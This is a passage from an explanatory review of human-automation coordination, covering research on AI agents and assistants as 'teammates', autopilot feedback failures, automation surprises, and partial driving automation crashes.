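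Models also have trouble repairing misunderstandings with each other. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, gave pairs of GPT-4o agents puzzles in which each had information or tools that the other lacked. In one, an agent described four abstract shapes so that its partner could put them in order. The pairs solved 60.5 percent of 400 puzzles, but only 34 percent of those with the shapes. They often repeated an approach after feedback had shown that it didn't work. Instructions aimed at the common failures raised the average to 70.5 percent in another 200 conversations. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so these rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the improvement shows that some of the failures didn't come from a lack of ability.

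People seem to value agents that communicate. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), 30 people worked with agents on a shared task. They found the information they got more useful when it came from agents that both offered and requested information than when it came from agents trained to do neither.

### What clarifying questions do to the person

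A clarifying question can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, a plan might let someone install the lock themselves, as they preferred, but have it delivered in two weeks when it had to be in place within one.

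The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers (55 seconds on average, against 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52 percent against 39). They accepted more of the correct answers too (76 percent against 61), so the questions made them less critical in general. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60 percent of answers with a mistake there and 43 percent of those with a mistake elsewhere.

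This looks like a risky inference up the joint action ladder, in which people assumed that because the assistant had taken in one preference, it had dealt correctly with everything related to it. Zheng and colleagues point out that people may instead have relaxed because the answer matched their own choice, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants might also have checked more carefully if they'd had to live with the results.

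Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants show which requirements they have checked and which parts of an answer rest on assumptions. Marking a whole topic as covered could make the problem worse. For the smart lock, the assistant could put the delivery date next to the deadline so the buyer can see that the lock will arrive a week late.

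## Can a machine be a teammate?

A machine that warns people before it drops out and helps clear up misunderstandings does some of what a good colleague does. Many researchers who study joint activity therefore want machines to be "team players". Others think the comparison misleads both engineers and the people who work with the machines.

Both camps can draw on a flight simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Klein and colleagues describe. Air traffic control clears a pilot to land on runway 24 left and sets altitude limits for several points on the way down. The pilot enters all this into the flight computer. Because of an equipment failure, the controllers then switch the aircraft to runway 24 right. The altitude limits still apply, but the computer deletes them when the pilot enters the new runway. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18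 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the computer had done. Twelve of the other 14 noticed too late to stay within the limits.

A human copilot would probably have kept to the limits, since the change of runway did not affect them. Engineers could conclude that the computer should behave more like a copilot, while airlines could conclude that pilots should stop expecting it to do so.

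### The ten challenges

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004), sets out what a machine would need in order to work with people as part of a team. The first challenge concerns the Basic Compact, the agreement to support coordination, and the last concerns the effort of coordinating. The table groups the challenges by purpose and applies each to the flight computer.

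| Purpose | Challenge | What the flight computer might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the work | Taking part in a Basic Compact | warn the crew as soon as it can't meet a limit it has accepted |
| | Negotiating goals | ask whether the old limits still apply to the new runway |
| | Planning together | let the crew change one part of the descent and keep the rest |
| Understanding each other | Modelling what the others intend and how they are doing | detect that the crew have fallen behind in preparing to land |
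| | Being predictable, and predicting others | treat every change of runway alike, and anticipate the crew's next step |
| | Showing its status and intentions | display the altitude it will aim for next, and any limit it has dropped |
| | Interpreting signals | treat a long pause or hurried typing as a possible sign of trouble |
| Changing course | Being directable | obey a minimum altitude that the crew can set and change in flight |
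| Saving attention and effort | Managing attention | point out the deleted limits before the descent begins |
| | Controlling coordination costs | let the crew restore all the limits with one key press |

Some of these need only ordinary programming. Klein, Woods and colleagues recommend making machines directable through policies, which are rules people can change while a machine is running, without rewriting its software. In their longer chapter on common ground, Klein and colleagues add that a separate program enforces these rules, so a faulty machine can't bypass them. A minimum altitude enforced this way would protect the aircraft even if the flight computer had lost its other limits.

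Judging when to interrupt someone is much harder for a machine than for a person. Flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center talk on audio channels called voice loops. Before contacting a colleague on a different subsystem, a controller would listen to that colleague's loop to find out how busy they were. A flight computer usually has no comparable information. Some researchers have tried to provide it by taking physiological measurements of the operator, but Woods and the aviation researcher Charles Billings doubted that this would work well. They thought machines were so much worse than people at coordinating that human-machine teams would always be difficult to design.

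Putting information where everyone can see it doesn't solve the problem either. During an army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large map display shared by the whole command post. The brigade commander still radioed a staff member to point it out, because the display didn't show who had noticed the change.

Klein and colleagues estimate that confirming receipt of an email takes each person five or ten seconds. Two people who exchanged 100 messages a day and confirmed every one would together spend 17 to 33 minutes a day on receipts. A machine that announced everything it did would place a similar burden on a crew. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had a program estimate whether an interruption would be useful enough to justify disturbing the user, which is better than always or never interrupting.

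Klein, Woods and colleagues did not think any machine of their time or the foreseeable future could take full part in the kind of Basic Compact that people make. They thought some machines might eventually join a team "in the way a young child or a novice can", with a literal understanding of language, poor anticipation and little sense of nuance. Their example was a driver who wants the least confusing route. The online maps of 2004 could find the fastest or shortest route, but the least confusing one depends on which roads and landmarks the driver already knows.

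The comparison with a child is now outdated with respect to language. A chatbot can discuss landmarks with the driver, although current models seldom ask for missing details unless developers train them to. The flight computer had a more basic problem. It deleted instructions that were still in force and barely showed that it had, and better language skills wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### Obligations without a mind

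When people and machines fail together, investigators have traditionally looked for human error. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many such systems work only because people are resourceful enough to make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. They therefore use "team player" for a machine whose actions people can follow and redirect, which doesn't require the machine to have feelings or ambitions.

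Klein and colleagues used the word "teamwork" in a similar spirit. They sympathized with Clancey's view that software agents are only assistants, but kept the word because it might help developers avoid unpleasant surprises. They also warned against copying people for its own sake, which would be like insisting that an aircraft flap its wings because birds do. They did not think help always saves effort, since a parent whose five-year-old helps with the dishes has to supervise the child.

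Their argument rests on the idea that the work itself creates the need to coordinate. If a pilot's next action depends on the target altitude, the pilot needs to know that altitude whether a person or a program chooses it. The machine can report it without understanding why it matters.

This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't mean a machine should do exactly what a person would. People often predict what a colleague will do by considering what they would do themselves. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that this rarely works with machines, and the pilots who assumed the computer would remember the limits show why. A machine may therefore have to reveal things a human copilot could leave unsaid, which is why Klein, Woods and colleagues reject the advice to make automation barely noticeable.

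### What robots lack

In 2007, the communication researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. They thought people would reject robots that lacked humanlike mental models, which are people's internal pictures of how things work and what others are thinking. In *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), Groom draws on research on human teams to list the requirements for a teammate. Teammates share a goal and a mental model of the task, put the team's needs before their own, and see their dependence on each other as a good thing. They also know their roles, carry them out and trust one another.

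Groom argues that all of this depends on conversation. A rescuer who can't discuss the goal with a robot can't be sure that it shares the goal, and so can't trust it when lives are at risk. Human rescuers also balance several goals at once, such as surviving, protecting each other and finding victims, while a robot has a few simple, assigned goals. It might drive into a burning building and stay there until it is destroyed, even if its designers gave it the goal of avoiding danger. Groom expects its human teammates to feel frustrated and even betrayed. In a human team, whoever damages trust has to acknowledge it and try to repair the relationship.

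Part of this argument is out of date. Groom wrote that no robot had come close to holding a full conversation, but language models now do so routinely. However, fluent conversation doesn't guarantee a shared goal, and models still have trouble repairing misunderstandings.

The burning building example is also a weaker objection to robot teammates than it seems. A rescue team may send a robot into a fire because losing it is better than losing a person. The team has a problem if it didn't expect the robot to go in, or was counting on it elsewhere, but engineers can address this by making the robot predictable and easy to recall. Groom even allows that a robot might successfully fake mental models if some internal system serves a similar purpose and people can infer a shared understanding from the robot's behaviour. This is close to Klein and colleagues' view that behaviour is what coordination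 requires.

Groom has stronger evidence that people respond socially to machines whatever their designers intend. In one study of families who owned a Roomba, half developed a social relationship with the vacuum cleaner, naming it, talking to it and arranging "play dates" at which several Roombas cleaned together. There are also anecdotal reports of soldiers grieving over damaged robots. So a company can't assume that customers will treat its product as a tool just because it avoids the word "teammate".

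### Shneiderman's supertools

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should stop using human teams as their model. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that Nass's earlier work contains a fallacy. Nass had shown that people respond socially to humanlike computers, but it doesn't follow that humanlike computers are the best design. Shneiderman welcomes Groom and Nass's later conclusion that "robots fail as teammates".

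Shneiderman proposes two other names, supertool and tele-bot. A supertool is any technology that greatly extends what people can do, such as a microscope or a bulldozer. A tele-bot is a device that a person controls, often from a distance, even if it does a great deal automatically. The da Vinci surgical robot is a tele-bot because a surgeon guides its instruments from a console. Dozens of operators on Earth work on the Mars rovers, which combine remote control with automatic obstacle avoidance. Such machines can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control.

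One of Shneiderman's main reasons for rejecting "teammate" is that computers are never legally or morally responsible for what they do. Neil Armstrong was in charge of the Moon landing even though the lander had plenty of automation. Shneiderman also approves of the US Air Force's change from calling its drones "unmanned" to "remotely piloted", since the newer name makes it clear that a pilot is responsible.

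Shneiderman also argues that designers who make machines imitate people may waste what computers do best. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its surroundings to the operator in text messages, although a photograph would have given more detail more quickly. By contrast, more than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year for the Bloomberg Terminal, a system for financial traders that was not designed to resemble a colleague. It spreads large amounts of data across several windows that stay where the user put them, and clicking in one window brings up related information in the others.

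The rescue robot is a good warning against a bad choice of display, but it doesn't show a fault in research on coordination. Klein, Woods and colleagues would also want the operator to see the robot's surroundings quickly. The da Vinci robot is an easy case for Shneiderman's approach because the surgeon directs its movements continuously. The approach is harder to apply to a machine that acts while its operator is doing something else. The flight computer is a tool under a pilot's control, but an engineer can't tell from that label whether it should keep the altitude limits.

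The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Shneiderman does not object to users calling their computers teammates, and he recommends building limited, proven features of teammate designs into devices that people control. Klein, Woods and colleagues present their challenges partly as cautionary tales about technology that disrupts coordination, as Shneiderman notes, but also as a blueprint for designing and evaluating machines, which he does not mention.

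### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about teammates runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Clancey's objection and most of Groom's remarks about goals and motives concern whether machines have intentions. That is a question for philosophers and cognitive scientists, and answering it wouldn't settle what the flight computer should do when the runway changes.

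Whether people should treat machines as colleagues is a question about attitudes and habits, such as how carefully people check a machine's work and whom they blame for its mistakes. Only experiments can show which attitudes help. Knowing whether a machine has intentions wouldn't settle the question, because a machine with intentions could still be unreliable, and people might work better with a mindless machine if they treated it politely.

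Whether research on teams leads to good designs has to be judged by the designs themselves. Engineers can borrow the idea of giving notice before dropping out of a task without calling the machine a colleague. MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* turns research on teaming into interview topics for engineers who are planning a system. Questions about how experts improvise, for instance, lead to requirements for adaptability and directability. The guide shows that engineers can use the research, but not that the resulting systems work better. Jamieson and Skraaning have warned against relying on the teamwork metaphor alone.

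The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, also combine team language with older methods. Their report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defends levels of automation as a way to show how team members can share control of a function and to study how automation affects people's workload, awareness and performance. It says that Kaber and Endsley refuted the main objections to levels. This claim is too strong, because both had helped develop levels and the 2018 debate ended without agreement. But the report shows that researchers can describe people and AI as a team and still ask who does what.

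### Does the label change how people work?

Companies have started giving AI agents names, job titles and managers. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee. More than a fifth listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the consulting group used the same survey to test whether this affects how carefully managers check an AI's work. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* identifies their paper as *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, from July 2026. The researchers gave 1,261 managers five documents containing planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. According to SUCCESS, they told one group that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, another that a human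 colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. They considered 813 responses reliable.

Labeling the AI a team member rather than a tool made little difference overall, but it mattered among managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the org chart*, these managers monitored work from the AI team member 16 percent less intensively than work from the tool. They also relied more on other people's reviews and placed more of the responsibility on the AI. In an interview, one manager described colleagues saying "Kevin made a mistake" when an agent called Kevin gets something wrong.

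*AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18 percent fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work. The differences across the full sample were small, so this figure is not a good estimate of how the "employee" label would affect managers in general.

The result for the smaller group is a reason for caution, but it is less certain than the headlines suggest. If a little over a fifth of the 813 managers were in this group, it had fewer than 200 people, divided among three labels. The researchers assigned the labels at random but couldn't assign managers to companies. Putting AI on the organisation chart may make managers less careful, or companies that do so may differ in other ways. Alex-3 had a name as well as a role, so the name may have contributed. And because the managers reviewed finished documents, the experiment didn't test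 how people work with a machine that signals and responds.

Another experiment suggests that briefly describing a machine as a teammate may not even change how people see it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a working day with an AI system described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the average rating was 28 in the tool group and 31 in the teammate group. Both groups saw the system mainly as a tool, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

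The participants who did see the AI as a teammate reported much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together (the correlation was .80). This is weak evidence that seeing a machine as a teammate creates cohesion, because the two questionnaires asked about similar things. Someone who agrees with "The AI and I together form a social unit", from the teammate questionnaire, will probably also agree with "I have a good relationship with the AI", from the cohesion questionnaire.

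People can also feel more like a team without performing better. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived their collaboration but not how well they performed.

The choice between tool and teammate may also be too simple. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), people think of AI agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts. Each view brings different expectations about supervision and responsibility. Someone who thinks of an agent as an intern, for example, inspects its work closely, which would have helped the managers reviewing Alex-3's documents.

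None of these experiments shows that calling a machine a teammate improves the work, and the one by Wiles and colleagues suggests that it can make some people less careful. Companies therefore have little reason to use the label. But researchers have to vary a machine's behaviour separately from its name to find out whether team-like behaviour helps. They could give pilots a flight computer that either announces deleted limits or doesn't, and call each version a tool for half its pilots and a teammate for the other half.

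### Dropping the word

Most of joint activity theory applies whether or not a machine is called a "teammate". People still need to see what the machine is doing, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it. The machine has to give notice before it stops doing its part, help to correct misunderstandings, and avoid wasting people's attention. Engineers can test each of these requirements in a simulator. For example, they can count how many pilots notice in time that an altitude limit has been deleted.

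The parts of joint activity that depend on a partner with a stake in the outcome are harder to apply to machines. A flight computer has no interests to set aside, as people must under the Basic Compact, so engineers have to decide in advance which of its instructions take priority and when it must ask a person. An apology from the machine does little to restore trust unless somebody corrects the fault. A machine also can't share the blame, so each task needs a person who is accountable for the result.

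The compact also obliges the pilot, like the computer, to give notice before dropping out. If the computer is not a teammate, the pilot owes this notice to the rest of the crew and the passengers instead. But the computer may still need the information. If it is waiting for the pilot to confirm a new altitude and the pilot has turned to another problem, it has to detect this or get an answer another way.

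## What happens when a machine does more but shows less?

A machine that does more of a job needs fewer instructions. But giving instructions also helps a person keep track of the machine, because someone who has just told a robot to fetch a red block knows what the robot is doing. When the machine takes over such decisions, the person has less work but may not know as much about what the machine is doing. Researchers call it opacity when one party can't keep track of what the other is doing or will do next.

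Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, used a computer game to test this trade-off between burden and opacity. They predicted that more autonomy would improve a team's performance only up to a point, after which the problems caused by opacity would cancel the benefit of reduced effort.

### Blocks World for Teams

The game has nine rooms of coloured blocks and a drop zone. A person and a software agent each move a figure between the rooms, and together they have to deliver blocks to the drop zone in a set order of colours. Neither can see the other, and each sees only the blocks in its current room. The team loses a block if either player drops it in the hallway or delivers it out of order.

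The researchers wanted to rule out mistakes by the agent as a cause of poor results, so they designed it to make none. They gave it a complete memory of the rooms it had visited and the search method that most human players used. It reported when it had finished a task, but never which blocks it had found on the way or what it would do next. They then varied how much the person had to decide for it.

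| Autonomy | What the person tells the agent | What the agent settles by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each small step, such as entering a room or picking up a block | nothing |
| 2 | larger steps, such as going to a room and entering it | how to combine the small steps |
| 3 | which colour to find or deliver | which rooms to search |
| 4 | to achieve the goal | everything, including which block to fetch |

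Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology practised until they were competent, played once at each degree of autonomy, and then ranked the four agents. The more autonomous the agent, the less demanding they found it to work with and the fewer commands they gave it, but the less aware they felt of what it was doing and would do next. On the Friedman test, which compares rankings, the differences scored 34.2 for how demanding the agents were and 49.7 for how aware the students felt, both well above the 7.8 needed for significance.

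The effect on speed was much less clear. Average completion time got worse at the highest degree of autonomy, as predicted, but the differences among the four degrees could easily have been due to chance (p = .20). Johnson and colleagues point out that times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, whereas a typical error, such as fetching a block that the team didn't need, added only about 30 seconds. They add that 20 students (83 percent) were fastest with one of the three less autonomous agents. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would predict 18 (75 percent) if autonomy made no difference.

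The errors are better evidence. The agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often at the highest degree than at any other, a significant difference. The two players also spent time holding blocks of the same colour, almost always at the highest degree, partly because the design let the agent choose its own block only at that degree. The students lost ten blocks, five of them at the highest degree and three at the lowest. Johnson and colleagues attribute the losses at the highest degree to opacity and those at the lowest to the effort of giving so many commands. This is plausible, but ten blocks are too few to be sure.

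The teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every degree of autonomy. A manager who judged the agents by how busy they were would still have chosen the fourth and most autonomous one, because it spent the least time waiting. The students preferred the third agent, and 63 percent thought its team had performed best, against 17 percent for the fourth. One student described the third agent as "automatic, but still have control". Another called it the cleverest, although the fourth could do more.

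The trade-off can be written as a simple sum:

time saved = commands avoided × time per command − extra conflicts × time lost per conflict

If the fourth agent spares a student ten commands that take three seconds each, one unnecessary 30-second trip cancels the gain. A designer could reduce the conflicts by having the agent announce which block it will fetch, though the student would need a second or two to read the message.

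Johnson and colleagues did not test such an agent. They deliberately left out all support for coordination except the completion reports, so their experiment can't show that better support would have prevented the errors. The fourth agent also didn't let the students control what it did next, which may have caused some of the trouble that the researchers attributed to opacity. To separate these causes, they would have needed to test each degree of autonomy both with and without announcements. A short game with nothing at stake also can't show how large the effect would be in a cockpit.

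Even so, the experiment adds to the lumberjack trade-off, in which more automation does harm when it fails. The agent in this experiment hindered people even though it never failed.

### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had made a similar argument about aircraft in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He argued that accidents happened because machines did their work without giving the crew continual feedback about it, and that people were wrong to blame too much automation.

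Norman imagines a captain who hands over control, first to the autopilot and then to the first officer. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. If the aircraft starts pulling to one side, the autopilot corrects it without telling the captain. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause.

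The main real case is a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. The outer right engine lost power, which pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the captain regained control. Norman writes that the crew had too little time to work out what was wrong.

The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, describes how the flight engineer saw that the engine wasn't responding and told the captain that it had flamed out. For 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain concentrated on the falling airspeed and didn't notice how far the autopilot was turning the control wheel to the left to hold the aircraft level, eventually by almost 23 degrees. The main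 instrument for judging the aircraft's attitude showed the wings level or nearly level, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. When the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was already banking to the right. It rolled further and entered cloud, where the crew became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

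The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The investigators' reasoning partly supports Norman's diagnosis, though their conclusion sounds like the opposite. They thought a captain flying by hand, as the training recommended, would probably have noticed the growing pull to the right, because keeping the aircraft level would have taken more and more effort. The autopilot made that effort instead, so the captain did not feel the pull.

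The wheel's position was visible throughout, so the problem wasn't a lack of data. The wheel was also visible during a fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987. The autopilot had turned it to balance a wing that was losing fuel, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the simulator also failed to notice that the wheel had turned, despite having read the report of the original incident.

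Norman also describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain of a commuter aircraft was incapacitated, perhaps already dead, during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered anyway. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases support Norman's claim that silence is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying. They also show that the talkative first officer in the thought experiment represents only good crews.

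Designers understandably leave feedback out because the automation works without it. An autopilot that holds the wings level meets its specification even if nobody knows how much it is correcting. Norman thought any competent programmer could add a warning for one known problem, such as a growing correction. But in 1989, nobody knew how to build a machine that would recognise unusual trends in general and report them without becoming a nagging "back-seat driver".

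Norman concluded that automation had reached an awkward "intermediate level of intelligence", and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. It could take over routine work but couldn't handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. An autopilot could tell the crew much more without doing any more of the flying, so this isn't quite an argument against intermediate levels of automation. But in a later essay about automated cars, Norman instead described the argument as a claim that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to be complacent. Better feedback might not cure complacency, so the two versions have different implications for designers.

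### Automation surprises

An autopilot that compensates silently is still doing what the crew asked, but pilots can also be wrong about what they asked for. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to describe automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. Pilots describing such incidents ask questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

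A mode is a setting that determines how a machine interprets commands. Suppose a pilot uses one knob to set either the angle of descent or its speed, depending on the mode, and dials in 33. In one mode, the aircraft descends at 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet a minute at 140 knots. In the other, it descends at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. A pilot who has lost track of the mode makes a mode error. Woods and Sarter count this as a breakdown of the human-machine system, because it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device in which the same action has two meanings.

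Pilots may lose track because they aren't the only ones who change the mode. A flight computer can switch modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, for example, or when the pilot enters something that its software treats as a reason to switch. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three things coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
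- The crew have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews seldom discover the misunderstanding from their displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, and by then they may have little time to recover. For example, most of the pilots who noticed that their flight computer had deleted their altitude limits after a runway change did so too late.

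The displays showed the current mode as a short label among the other instruments. One pilot told the researchers that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish observability from the availability of data. A display has good observability if people can understand it with little effort, and the test is whether it helps them notice things they weren't looking for. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next, and let a pilot recognise trouble at a glance. The moving map for horizontal navigation already did this, but cockpits had nothing as good for climbs and descents.

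Woods and Sarter, like those who blame the crews, wanted more training, but the training managers they spoke to were already short of time. Airlines taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots' skill prevented most surprises from having serious consequences, so accidents of this kind were rare, and accident statistics are a poor measure of how often coordination breaks down.

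A crew that notices a surprise still needs a way to correct it. Often the only option is to switch off the automation and do everything by hand, in a situation that may already be getting worse. Woods and Sarter compare this to a colleague who says, "either you do it or I'll do it". Many car makers have adopted the same arrangement.

### Why SAE levels 2 and 3 are joint activity

The table shows how SAE's six levels divide the work between the car and the driver. It follows the summary in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018).

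| SAE level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | may warn or brake briefly in an emergency | drives |
| 1, driver assistance | steers or controls speed | does the other, watches the road and the system |
| 2, partial | steers and controls speed | watches the road and the system, steps in when necessary |
| 3, conditional | also watches the road | takes over when the car asks |
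| 4, high | drives and deals with emergencies, under limited conditions | decides when to use it |
| 5, full | does so everywhere | has no driving duties |

At level 2, the list assigns motion control to the car and watching for hazards to the driver. These tasks overlap, because a driver who sees a stopped vehicle has to brake or steer around it, and braking and steering are also the car's tasks. Seppelt and colleagues conclude that neither party fully controls the car. The driver needs to know whether the car has detected the stopped vehicle, and the car can safely leave the hazard to the driver only if the driver is looking.

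At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. How much warning the driver needs depends on what the driver is doing, and whether the driver can respond depends on how early and clearly the car signals. The driver and the car therefore depend on each other at level 3 as well as level 2, and at both levels a driver who switches the system on intends to drive with its help. The request to take over at level 3 also gives the kind of notice that the Basic Compact requires before a party drops out. At level 2, such notice isn't guaranteed, and the driver has to discover that the car has missed something. Seppelt and colleagues warn that a car may also fail silently at level 3, when the driver is even less likely to be watching.

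Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argue that the level 2 definition hides this dependence. The definition requires the driver to perform "the remainder" of the driving task, decide when using the system is appropriate, and take over immediately whenever required. They compare this to a two-person team in which only one member has the instructions, while the other must be ready to finish the job without notice and takes all the blame if it goes wrong.

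SAE can reply that its levels are a classification and impose no requirements on designers. It also says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that they reflect what the manufacturer intends a feature to do. This is a fair defence of the scale, but it means a buyer or regulator can't tell from the label "level 2" whether a driver can actually supervise the feature.

Drivers may not know their part either. Seppelt and colleagues surveyed 292 people to test how well the public understood the SAE definitions and some plainer alternatives. People were best at telling the extremes apart, whichever wording they saw. The researchers suggested describing cars to the public with only two words, "driving" for anything that needs an engaged driver and "riding" for anything that doesn't. This makes clear who is responsible, but a driver supervising a level 2 car would still have to learn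 what to watch for.

### Where drivers look

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pools 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared level 2 driving with driving by hand. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. The paper expresses each result in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small difference, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

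| Outcome | Samples | Change with partial automation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | .50 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | +0.51 | < .001 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 10 | +0.28 | .017 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 3 | +0.76 | < .001 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 7 | +0.11 | .24 |

The finding about where drivers look is the most reliable. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. The measure counts glances at the instrument panel as looking away, although a driver may look there to check on the automation. But drivers also looked less at the road and more at other places off it, so checking on the automation doesn't explain the whole change.

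The result for side tasks is much less certain, because it comes mostly from three simulator samples and there were signs of publication bias. In the only study that let drivers choose when to use the automation, they did fewer side tasks when they could choose than when the researchers told them when to use it. But two studies found that people already experienced with such systems did more side tasks when the automation was on, while newcomers did not. Tests on newcomers may therefore miss a habit that develops over months.

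More autonomy clearly reduced workload in Blocks World, but it seems to make little difference on average for drivers, who supervise instead of steering. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, however, they rated automated driving as clearly less demanding than manual driving (a difference of 0.58), although tests of their reaction times suggested it was slightly more demanding.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising is boring and that drivers look around to keep themselves stimulated. This fits the data, but their analysis didn't test it. The analysis also didn't compare different designs of level 2 system, so it can't show whether a car that kept drivers better informed would also keep their eyes on the road.

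### Fatal crashes

In March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he wasn't paying attention, and that the car had given him several warnings. Canellas and Haga reply that such crashes are foreseeable, because researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine for long periods.

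Investigators at the NTSB (2026) reached a more divided verdict on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The crashes happened in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 and in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024 (Collision Repair Mag). In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles on an interstate highway. The two crashes killed three people in the stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact.

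According to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central display just before hitting a stopped Honda at 74 miles per hour. At that speed, a car covers about 66 metres during a two-second glance. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and looking at a phone. The NTSB gave alcohol impairment as the probable cause of that driver's failure to respond. It also noted that another car had swerved around the same stopped vehicles moments earlier, but its driver then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. A sober driver watching the road might have had a little time to react.

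The investigators also found that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, and they criticised the limits of the driver monitoring system, which is supposed to detect whether the driver is paying attention. The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and keep drivers attentive, and federal performance standards for partial automation. It can't impose these measures itself, as that power lies with regulators such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose defects office opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto.

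Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. That finding can be true without settling who or what was at fault. Woods and Sarter heard the same defence from aircraft designers, who said after accidents that the system had "performed as designed". BlueCruise's design relied on the driver to deal with whatever the car missed, and in both crashes the driver was looking elsewhere.

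### Bad coordination or human limits?

All of these cases have two rival explanations. Designers may have given people too little information and too few ways to intervene, in which case they should improve the displays and controls. Or people may be unable to watch a reliable machine for long, whatever it shows them. If so, designers should stop asking them to supervise.

Blocks World clearly supports the first explanation. The students were busy with their own part of the game and didn't have to monitor anything for long, so lapses in vigilance can't explain their conflicts with the agent. Such lapses also can't explain many automation surprises, which happen while pilots are actively entering commands. The Philadelphia crash fits the second explanation better, because a display of the car's intentions would not have helped a drunk driver who was looking at a phone.

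Most of the other evidence fits both explanations. The 747 captain's autopilot gave poor feedback, but the flight had also lasted about ten hours. The NTSB considered boredom and fatigue and found little sign that either had impaired the first officer or the flight engineer. Some of the driving studies found that reactions slowed more over time with automation on, as the vigilance explanation predicts, but others found signs of the opposite.

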